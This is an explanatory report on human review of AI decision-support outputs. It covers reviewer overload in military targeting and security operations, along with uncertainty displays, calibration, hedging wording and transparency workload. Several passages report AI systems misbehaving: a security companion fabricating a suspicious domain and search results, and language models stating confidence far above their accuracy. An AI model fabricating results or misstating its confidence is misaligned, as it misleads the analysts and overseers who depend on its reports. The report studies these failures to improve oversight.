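The Israeli military rejected this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the conditions of international law and the military's own restrictions.

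Records of when analysts opened the underlying evidence, and for how long, would be a better guide to how they checked it than official rules or officers' recollections. A rule can require an independent examination without showing how long the examinations took, and one officer's recollection does not show how everyone worked. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that, without privileged access, it is hard to identify the precise role of a decision support system in a particular use of force.

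### Software that gives time back

A tool can also reduce overload by doing the work that keeps people from examining the evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a university's security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible intrusions. Most alerts are harmless, but to find this out an analyst has to look up an address in one system, copy the result into the next, and so on. Judging the alert takes only a small part of the time.

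Two doctoral students worked at the centre as analysts during the 14-month project and built an AI companion that carries out these searches and drafts a report. The companion can read the centre's systems but not change them, and the analyst makes the final decision. Experienced analysts could choose to use it during the last four months. The study examines the 108 alerts that six of them investigated with the companion.

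The analysts hardly used the first version of the companion, which presented its search results as text. The text was accurate, but they could not tell a real result from an invented one without repeating the search, and one analyst insisted on doing so. The students then added automatic screenshots of the search results. The language model could write false text but could not produce these images, so an analyst could confirm a result at a glance. Analysts had used the companion for only three alerts before the screenshots were added, but they used it for 48% of all alerts in the last four weeks of the period studied. Other changes, including a new report layout, may have contributed to the increase.

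Three analysts used the companion often enough for a comparison of times.

| Analyst | Median time with the companion | Analyst's own estimate of time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 9.9 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |
| A3 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of alert |
| A5 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine alert, 20 to 30 for a complex one |

Banstola and colleagues estimate a time saving of 30% to 50%. The measured times include interruptions, so the true saving could be larger. But the times for working by hand come from memory, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the companion and may have picked ones that suited it. For A5, the figures do not clearly show any saving.

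Analyst A2 said that the companion left more time to go into depth. The records show that the analysts used at least part of its text for 98 of the 108 alerts but agreed with its verdict on only 72. They deleted its recommended action in 34 cases. One analyst asked where a suspicious web domain had come from and found that the companion had made it up.

Other results are less reassuring. The analysts sent a follow-up message about only 17 alerts, and copied the draft's text word for word into 35 reports. In 26 cases they deleted the companion's statement that it was uncertain. They often had good reason to be more confident, because they knew the university. For example, 15 of the alerts the companion called uncertain came from a type of connection that looked suspicious but was ordinary on a network full of students' own devices. But later readers of those reports would not know there had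 been any doubt.

The analysts never added an action that the companion had not recommended. They may have relied on local knowledge, since most alerts are harmless, or they may have wanted to close alerts quickly. No independent expert checked their verdicts, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The study shows that a tool can make checking take less effort, and probably less time, but not that the analysts' decisions became more accurate.

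### What decides between relief and overload

A tool relieves overload if it cuts the time per check by a larger factor than it increases the number of things to check. In the invented case, cutting each check from 40 minutes to 20 would raise the share of recommendations that reviewers can check from 36% to 72%. If the organisation then doubled the number of recommendations to 2,000, the share would fall back to 36%.

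The security companion had an advantage here because it investigated existing alerts and did not generate new ones. A targeting system that finds targets faster also gives people more targets to judge. Any gain in its operators' time to check therefore depends on commanders limiting the number of targets or adding staff as that number rises.

A tool that fetches the original evidence makes checking faster, but one that supplies only a conclusion saves time only if the operator trusts it, because anyone who wants to check must still find the evidence. Banstola and colleagues point out that automation defeats its purpose if verifying an answer takes longer than doing the work by hand.

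People must also have a reason to use the time they gain. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. They still solved only 46% of the problems on which the assistant was wrong, while people with the same rewards and feedback but no assistant solved 64%. The experiment did not test rewards and feedback separately, so it is unclear whether rewards alone would help in intelligence or military work, where the right answer may never become known. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) also suggests flagging when the AI is uncertain, but none of the three experiments tested this.

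The organisation has to decide what happens to any outputs that still go unchecked. Suppose the ten reviewers choose their 360 checks at random. Of the 640 recommendations they cannot check, about 64 will be wrong and 576 right. Letting all 640 through means about 64 wrong actions, and letting them all lapse means about 576 missed opportunities. Letting them lapse is better if a wrong action is more than nine times as bad as a missed opportunity. That may well be true of bombing a house, but it is almost certainly not true of sorting email.

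## Ways to show uncertainty and their effect on reliance

Reviewers who can't check every recommendation have no way to pick out the doubtful ones unless the interface shows the tool's confidence in each one. An uncertainty display is any sign of that confidence, such as a number, a phrase or a shade of colour. Many designers leave it out, sometimes deliberately.

### The case for hiding uncertainty

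For *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2019), Jessica Hullman surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others and interviewed 13 influential designers. They generally saw the value of showing uncertainty, but the norm was to leave it out. A designer might reasonably fear that showing uncertainty will reduce trust, that users will misread the display, or that the confidence figures are wrong.

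Showing uncertainty appears to lower trust only a little. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes four experiments and a field trial on the BBC News website, using news-style texts on subjects such as climate change and immigration. Adding a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while expressing the uncertainty in words reduced it somewhat more. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports that, among 10,519 people, a range around a COVID-19 statistic may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not lower trust in the source.

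People react differently to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that in several studies 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. All this research concerns published statistics, so it may not fully apply to AI. Some loss of trust is desirable, because trusting an uncertain figure less shows that the reader has understood the uncertainty.

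Misreading confidence labels is a more serious problem. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about labels such as "85% confident". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to.

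Hiding the confidence figure does not prevent misunderstanding, because people also read confidence into a plain message. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), people watched recordings of an AI placing puzzle pieces on someone's instructions. Those who saw only the AI's ordinary messages rated its apparent confidence at 85.5 out of 100, although it had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Labelling the figure more clearly is better than hiding it. For example, "Right in 85 of 100 similar cases" leaves less room for misunderstanding than "85% confident".

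The third fear is often justified. In a larger set of 554 moves from the same puzzle task, GPT-4.1's generation probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but only 53% of the moves were right. The researchers used the known results to rescale the probabilities, which lowered the average confidence to 53% and the expected calibration error from 44 points to 16. Rescaling did not make the score better at identifying errors. When one right and one wrong move were picked at random, the right one had the higher rescaled score only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Designers can correct overconfidence if they have records of past results. But a score that barely separates right from wrong is a poor guide to individual decisions, so there is a good case for leaving it off the screen.

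### One forecast in five formats

Suppose a tool forecasts a 70% chance that lorries can cross the northern bridge tomorrow, a 20% chance that only cars can, and a 10% chance that the bridge will be closed. An interface could show this forecast in several ways.

| Format | What the operator sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Passable for lorries: 70%" | How much evidence the figure rests on |
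| Verbal hedge | "Probably passable for lorries" | Whether "probably" means 55% or 90% |
| Range | "Passable for lorries: 55–85%" | Which part of the range is most likely |
| Set of possible answers | "Passable for lorries, or for cars only" | Which answer is more likely |
| Graded colour | The bridge in a medium shade of green | The exact figure, unless the map has a key |

The choice of format matters most when the forecast is close to the operator's threshold. A commander who will send lorries only if the chance is above 80% can see that 70% is too low, but can't tell whether "probably" is high enough. The range includes the threshold, which suggests that another photograph could change the decision. Colour helps operators compare many bridges at a glance, as soft highlighting does with search targets, but makes it hard to read off a single value.

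Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

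Reliance differed by 32 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident", although the two phrases sound similar. "I would answer", which states no degree of confidence, earned more reliance than "pretty sure". The percentages all move in steps of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The larger ones suggest a risk in letting a language model choose its own hedges.

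Users can miss a probability that appears only on request. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025) compared two military map displays showing possible targets identified by an AI program. One printed the probability of each identification beside the target, while the other showed a dot that revealed the probability when the user moved the pointer over it. Users understood the situation better with the printed labels, which they could not overlook. The study had few users and tested only these two designs.

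### Sets of possible answers

A set display offers every answer that the software cannot reasonably rule out. A clear case gets one answer and a doubtful case gets several, so the size of the set is itself a sign of uncertainty. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing these sets so that they contain the true answer at a chosen rate. Its commonest form works in four steps:

1. **Choose a rate and collect past cases.** The designer decides that the sets should contain the true answer at least 90% of the time, and collects 99 bridges whose true condition is known and which played no part in training the model.
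2. **Score each past case.** The score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. If the model gave "closed" 30% and the bridge was closed, the score is 0.7. High scores mean that the truth surprised the model.
3. **Find the cutoff.** For n past cases and an allowed error rate α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th score. Suppose that it is 0.85.
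4. **Build the set for a new case.** The set includes every answer whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

The set for the northern bridge therefore contains "passable for lorries" (70%) and "cars only" (20%), but not "closed" (10%). A bridge with probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1% would get a single answer.

The guarantee assumes that the new bridge is the same sort of case as the 99 old ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. A poor model produces larger sets, but they still contain the true answer at least 90% of the time.

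The 90% guarantee applies only on average across all cases. Suppose that 80 of every 100 bridges are easy to judge and 20 are hard. Sets that contain the truth for 98% of the easy bridges and 58% of the hard ones meet the target, since 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 58 = 90. But a commander who consults the tool only about hard bridges would get a set without the true answer 42% of the time. The guarantee also doesn't mean that 90% of single-answer sets are right. It fails if circumstances change, for example if all the past cases come from a dry summer and the river is now in flood. And a set that lists all three bridge conditions meets the guarantee but doesn't help the commander.

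Two experiments from 2024 suggest when conformal prediction sets are useful. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell et al.) reports a randomised trial in which people made more accurate decisions with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the truth equally often. The varying size seems to have helped. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* compared conformal sets with showing the model's top answer or top few answers. For easy images, people did no better with the sets and sometimes did worse. The sets, especially small ones, helped with images unlike the model's training data. People most need help with these unfamiliar images, but the sets' formal guarantee may not hold for them.

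### Confidence scores

If people accept fewer of a tool's outputs after an interface starts showing uncertainty, they may have become better at spotting errors, or they may trust the tool less overall. To tell which, researchers have to measure how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, because a useful display increases the difference between these rates.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle ice on an aircraft. Thirty instructor pilots flew approaches in a simulator. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, and half also saw its current confidence, which changed during the flight. Those who saw its current confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.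 A general loss of trust in the system would not explain these better decisions.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, got a less encouraging result. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made a prediction and then chose between it and an AI program's. Half of the workers also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the program was right about similar people.

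As intended, workers who saw the confidence scores switched to the program's prediction much more often when its confidence was above 80% than when it was lower. Workers who didn't see the scores switched about equally often whatever the program's confidence. But the scores didn't make the workers' final predictions more accurate, because the program and the workers did worse on the same cases. Even when its confidence was low, the program was right slightly more often than the workers were.

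Suppose a program is right in 60 of 100 low-confidence cases. An operator who overrides it every time gains 15 right decisions if their own judgement is right in 75 of those cases, but loses 5 if it is right in 55. People can use a confidence score to decide when to doubt the program, but this helps only if they have something better to rely on. The pilots could feel how the aircraft responded, whereas the workers had nearly the same data as the program. Zhang and colleagues gave some workers one fact that the program lacked, marital status, but this did not help them much. With only nine people in each combination of conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

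### "I'm not sure, but..."

Language models can express doubt in the answer itself. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine that answered half of the questions correctly. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (75% against 81%) and answered more questions correctly (73% against 64%). Hedges without an "I", such as "There is uncertainty, but", had weaker effects that could be due to chance. Poelitz and colleagues overlook the nine-point gain when they cite the experiment as showing that hedges lower acceptance without improving accuracy. Even with first-person hedges, people who used the AI were no more accurate than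 people who worked without it, who got 74% right.

The improvement is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges without regard to whether an answer was right. In the group with first-person hedges, people got 52% of questions right when the AI was wrong and hedged, and 44% when it was wrong and didn't. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy by only about three points, from 92% to 89%. The hedges probably led some people to search the internet, which tends to show whether an answer is right. People in this group reported searching for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

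People who cannot check an AI's answer elsewhere depend on it to hedge in the right places. The 210 people in the puzzle experiment had no outside source, so they had to judge from the conversation whether the AI had chosen the piece its partner meant. Each person saw one version of the messages.

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
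| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Describing the piece helped a good deal, even though it expressed no doubt, because people could compare the description with the instruction. Adding hedges to wrong moves let people tell the difference about as well as those who could see the board.

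No real product could place hedges this well, because the researchers used the right answers to place them. When they used the model's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the hedges were on wrong moves, but 64% of all moves were wrong, so placing the hedges at random would have done almost as well. People then accepted fewer right moves than they did with the description alone, and the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong moves fell from 21 percentage points to 10. The decline was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows that these hedges failed to help but not that they did harm.

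### Uncertainty about words, steps and whole answers

Some sentences in a long answer can be more reliable than others, so a more detailed uncertainty display should show people what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 university graduates who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. For each question, they saw an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, and they could open its links or search the web before deciding. Four of the eight GPT-4o-mini answers were wrong.

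The answers were the same for everyone, but the researchers divided people into four groups of 48 and varied the display:

- **No uncertainty.** People saw only the answer and its links.
- **Whole answer.** A red bar showed a single uncertainty score, which the model had estimated for its own answer.
- **Steps.** A diagram broke the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
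- **Words.** Each word had a red background that was darker if the model had given the word a low generation probability. People could point at a word to see its score, or set a threshold to hide the fainter marks.

The table gives the estimates from the paper's statistical models.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI overall | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy |
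|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display improved accuracy, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The word marks significantly increased agreement with the AI, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. Agreement rose by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the marks did not help people judge when it was right.

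The experiment does not show why, but people may have taken the unmarked words as safe, much as some mammogram readers took a missing mark as a sign that an abnormality was harmless. Generation probabilities also predict errors poorly, as the experiment with programmers showed. Some participants said the marks helped them find what to check, but others called them "visual noise".

The diagram of steps left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. The share of questions on which people clicked a link fell from 55.7% to 31.8%, and the share on which they searched the web fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of checking and used it in place of checking outside sources.

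The diagram may have helped people direct their checking to questions the AI got wrong. People who saw it searched on 33.9% of questions when the AI was wrong, about the overall rate for people with no display, but on only 15.7% when it was right. They were also less likely to click links when the AI was right. Nearly all of the drop in searching therefore came on questions where there was no error to find. Among people with no display, checking did not differ significantly between right and wrong AI answers.

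If so, it did not help them reach the right answer. Checking often failed because the questions were so hard. An uncertainty display can prompt people to check the evidence, but it can't give them the ability to understand it. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

Showing uncertainty for individual steps, or as a single score for the whole answer, also made people less sure of their own answers. On a five-point scale, their average confidence fell from 4.25 to 3.96 with the step display and to 4.09 with the single score. The drop was reasonable, since they got more than a third of the questions wrong, but it did not lead them to check more.

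An important weakness of the comparison is that the three displays differed in form as well as in detail: one was a bar, one a diagram and one a set of coloured words. The diagram also laid out arguments for and against the answer, which may have mattered more than the scores. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the different forms as realistic because each level of detail calls for its own method and picture. They also did not calibrate the scores, and language models' confidence scores are often too high for wrong answers. Calibrated scores might have led to better decisions, so the results count against these displays with these scores, not against detail in general.

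### Labels and warnings

Warren and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment in June 2025. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and most versions also showed a sign of high or low confidence, a row of source icons or both.

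The researchers assigned high- and low-confidence labels to answers regardless of whether the answers were correct. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 on average and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The same people's ratings averaged 3.77 for correct answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The labels therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, although both effects were small. The experiment could not show whether accurate labels would help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it did not test accurate labels.

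Once people learned whether the answer was correct, the type of sign no longer affected their trust. This finding is of little help in settings where people never learn that. Trust fell most when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence sign, so Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious confidence signs may be better for people seeking information. Cautious signs would protect a product's reputation, but signs that are too cautious also give people less reason to act on correct answers.

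A general warning gives people even less information about the answer in front of them. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared the usual one-line disclaimer with a series of cards that described particular risks of language models, with an example of each. The 500 participants then saw the same five chatbot conversations about health.

People who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information (2.73 on a five-point scale) than people who saw only the disclaimer (3.13). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was slightly lower with them (3.85 against 3.97), though the difference could be due to chance. People who knew more about AI did feel more confident after reading the cards. Participants did not have to tell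 right answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear whether the cards improved anyone's judgement.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers also try to shape how models express doubt. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, give more practical instructions. A model should express uncertainty when this would, or should, change what the user does, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. It should normally use everyday language and give percentages only if the user or developer asks.

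Linking uncertainty to the user's decision is sensible because it discourages hedging in every sentence. The preference for everyday language over numbers suits conversation but is more doubtful for decision support. A commander who acts only above 80% confidence, for example, needs a number. Developers of tools for such users would do well to ask for numbers, provided that someone has checked their calibration.

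The Model Spec also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The experiments support placing no answer above a hedged wrong one. In the puzzle experiment, people still accepted 34% of the wrong moves that carried a well-placed hedge.

Models express doubt far less often than this guidance would suggest. When Poelitz and colleagues gave three OpenAI models puzzle instructions with pictures of the board, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. Almost all of these requests were specific questions about which piece the person meant, which the person could answer at once. General hedges appeared less than 1% of the time.

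## The workload that uncertainty displays add, and when to show them

An operator with hundreds of outputs to judge may not have time to read a hedge or a probability on each one. Most research on this added workload comes from military and industrial experiments in which a person supervises robots, vehicles or a power plant. They usually test transparency, which is broader than uncertainty. A transparent interface shows what an automated system is doing, why, and what is likely to happen next.

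### Three levels of information

Much of this work builds on a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed largely at the US Army Research Laboratory. It starts from situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model divides what an interface can show about an automated agent into three levels. A program that plans routes for lorries might show the following:

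| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | "Send the convoy over the northern bridge" |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | "Shortest route; bridge standing in the latest photograph" |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and its uncertainty | "Arrival at 14:00 if the bridge is open; 70% chance that it is" |

Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as the interface showed more, because operators would have more to read. They thought software could offset part of the rise by calculating things operators would otherwise work out in their heads, such as a plan's chance of success. Designers can also leave out a level, since an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

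### Rated workload and response time

Operators' ratings of their own workload mostly do not show the expected rise. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) reports an experiment in which people sent unmanned vehicles on missions. An agent recommended a first and a second choice of plan for each mission, and was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Every participant used three versions of the interface. One showed the basic plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and a third also added its uncertainty. Performance improved as the interface showed more, and neither workload nor response time increased.

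In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants defended a base with a team of unmanned vehicles. When they saw more of the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, they performed better but took longer to respond, even though they did not report significantly more workload.

A delay that operators barely notice may still add up over a day. Suppose a display lengthens each decision from 30 seconds to 36. An operator who makes 600 decisions a day then needs six hours instead of five, or leaves 100 decisions unmade at the end of a five-hour shift. Someone rating the difficulty of a single decision has little reason to notice the extra hour, so evaluators who rely on ratings alone could approve such a display.

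*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is the widest survey of this evidence. It covers 17 experimental studies, only two of which found that transparency raised workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display. In the other, the increase came mainly from the NASA-TLX scale for physical demand, perhaps because people had more text to read. The other studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction. Twelve of the 17 studies tested people who were not experts in the task, and some samples were as small as ten.

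Operators can also supervise automation less well even when their workload stays the same. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear power plant operators. In the first two, the interface showed what the automation was doing beside the relevant component, and operators reported less workload. In the third, separate screens showed what an agent running the whole plant was doing. Operators reported the same workload as without these screens, but they detected fewer deviations in the process and did less checking.

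These studies rarely isolate the effect of uncertainty, because designers usually add it to displays that already show other information. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) separates the effects of each addition in the experiment by Mercado and colleagues. Adding the agent's reasoning raised the rate at which people accepted correct recommendations by 11 percentage points, to 87%. Adding uncertainty as well raised it only to 89%, a difference that could be due to chance. Uncertainty might help more with rejecting wrong recommendations, which this rate does not measure. Bhaskara also describes an experiment in which showing reasoning and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the interface also showed uncertainty.

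*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested transparency and confidence information separately. Greater transparency made decisions more accurate, sped up correct decisions and lowered workload ratings. Confidence information did not improve accuracy. A display's benefits can therefore come from the explanation and its costs from the confidence score, or the reverse, so designers need to test each separately.

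The form of the information also matters. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also reports faster correct decisions and lower workload, and suggests that icons and graphics were responsible, since earlier experiments had mostly used text. People became better at accepting good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice. A clear display also does not make up for having less time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a recommended vehicle. The shorter limit raised workload and reduced accuracy. Transparency helped in general but did not remove this loss.

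Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

Showing uncertainty as numbers or as symbols may make little difference to workload. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to answer customers' emails by picking one of eight prepared replies ranked by an AI system. One group saw the system's confidence in each reply as a decimal number, and the other saw it as a green, yellow or red traffic light. The average rated workload was 27 out of 100 with numbers and 32 with lights, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with no difference, but also with lights adding almost ten points.

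Both groups saw some sign of uncertainty, so the experiment cannot show whether such signs add workload. Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025) set out the original plan in *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*. It included a third group that would have seen no sign of uncertainty, which is the comparison a designer most needs.

### When a car hands back control

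In partly automated driving, the driver has to take back control. A meta-analysis by Vasta and Biondi (2025), *Effect of partially automated driving on mental workload*, found that drivers are more likely to look away from the road and do other things while the automation is on. Showing the car's uncertainty early could give them time to look back at the road.

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested a display of an automated car's uncertainty with 59 drivers in a simulator. Drivers who saw the display took over faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. The display apparently let them save their attention for the moments that required it.

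Kunze and colleagues found a less favourable balance between benefits and workload in 2019. Their display combined a number with a stylised heartbeat, and drivers did a visual search task while the car drove itself. Drivers who saw the display took over more safely and adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed, but their workload rose significantly and the display interfered with the search task.

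The workload probably rose because drivers needed their eyes for both the display and the search. Analysts and doctors have the same problem, since signs of doubt usually appear on the screen they are already reading. A sound or vibration might avoid it, but only for occasional warnings. Analysts and doctors also have to respond to warnings differently from drivers. A driver who sees a warning knows to take the wheel, but an analyst who learns that a report is doubtful still has to find out whether it is true.

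### Information that people do not read

Workload ratings may also stay low because people skip the extra information. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, and analyzed data from 283 participants. For each of 15 students, participants studied a table of grades, debts and family background and made a first prediction. They then saw an AI program's suggestion, with or without an explanation, and made a final prediction.

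To test attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it, and the researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well. The figure overstates how often people ignore explanations that matter, because this was the easiest case in the set, everyone had already chosen correctly, and the AI agreed with them.

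Their timings are better evidence. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation. They spent about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. Spending less time when the AI agrees is a sensible way to save effort, but it means that operators who have made the same mistake as the tool have the least reason to read the part of the display that might reveal it.

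Spending longer reading did not reliably improve people's judgement. They spent about four times as long on the AI's suggestion when it came with a written explanation as when it came alone, and they were more likely to change their minds. But the explanation persuaded those with no experience of AI almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Of these people, 77% switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73% switched when it was wrong and they were right.

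Showing intermediate steps has a similar limit. In a 2025 experiment, He and colleagues asked 233 people to check claims that each depended on several smaller facts. Some people worked through the AI's steps one at a time, while others saw only its overall advice. The steps helped in certain situations, such as when the advice was misleading, and mainly when people considered the steps seriously.

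A transparent interface may even reduce checking. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that transparency left accuracy and workload unchanged, but people verified the automation less. The paper describes this as a benefit because decisions became faster. In real work, the benefit would depend on whether the skipped checks would have revealed errors.

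### Showing doubt where it could change the decision

One way to limit reading is to leave out doubts that make no difference to what the operator does. Suppose that sending lorries to an impassable bridge costs 24 hours, and that an unnecessary detour costs six. The commander should then use the bridge only if the chance that it is passable exceeds 24 / (24 + 6), or 80%. A drone can settle the question in an hour. The check is worth making if

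chance that it changes the decision × hours saved by the change > 1 hour

| Chance that the bridge is passable | Decision without a check | Expected saving from a check |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Cross | 0.01 × 24 = 0.24 hours |
| 95% | Cross | 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 hours |
| 70% | Detour | 0.70 × 6 = 4.2 hours |
| 5% | Detour | 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 hours |

The interface should draw attention to the doubt in the second and third rows only. The tool is 95% sure that the bridge is open in the second row and 95% sure that it is closed in the fourth, so a display based on confidence alone would treat them alike. Of these two rows, only the second has a doubt that justifies sending the drone.

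The evidence for this approach is indirect. Bhaskara reviews an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route and gave a reason, such as dense fog. In one version, the agent also gave the age of the report, and performance got worse. The age seems to have created ambiguity, because operators had to work out for themselves whether an hour-old report of fog should change the route. The age of a report can still be vital, as when a photograph of a bridge was taken before a flood.

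The method fails when the software uses the wrong estimate of the harm an outcome would do. A detour that delays fuel by six hours is a nuisance, but the same detour might kill a patient in an ambulance. For the ambulance crew, a 5% chance that the bridge is open would be well worth checking, but a display built for fuel convoys would not show it, so the operator needs a way to enter what is at stake. People may also take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, as some radiologists did with unmarked mammograms.

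### Graded alarms

A graded alarm applies the idea of soft highlighting to warnings. It has several levels, so an operator can finish a sentence before responding to a weak warning and stop immediately for a strong one.

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested graded alarms with participants who did a tracking task while watching a set of numbers for signs of a signal. The colour of an alarm light, or the words of a synthetic voice, indicated how likely a signal was. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks, and did not necessarily add to the load on their attention. This is encouraging for operators who have to monitor something while they work, though the experiment was a simple laboratory one.

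Graded uncertainty displays can mislead people near the boundary between two levels. In the customer-service experiment by Markus and colleagues, the AI ranked the wrong reply first and the right reply second for two of the ten emails. The table shows how many people still found the right reply.

| Scores of the wrong and right reply | Lights beside them | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
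|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

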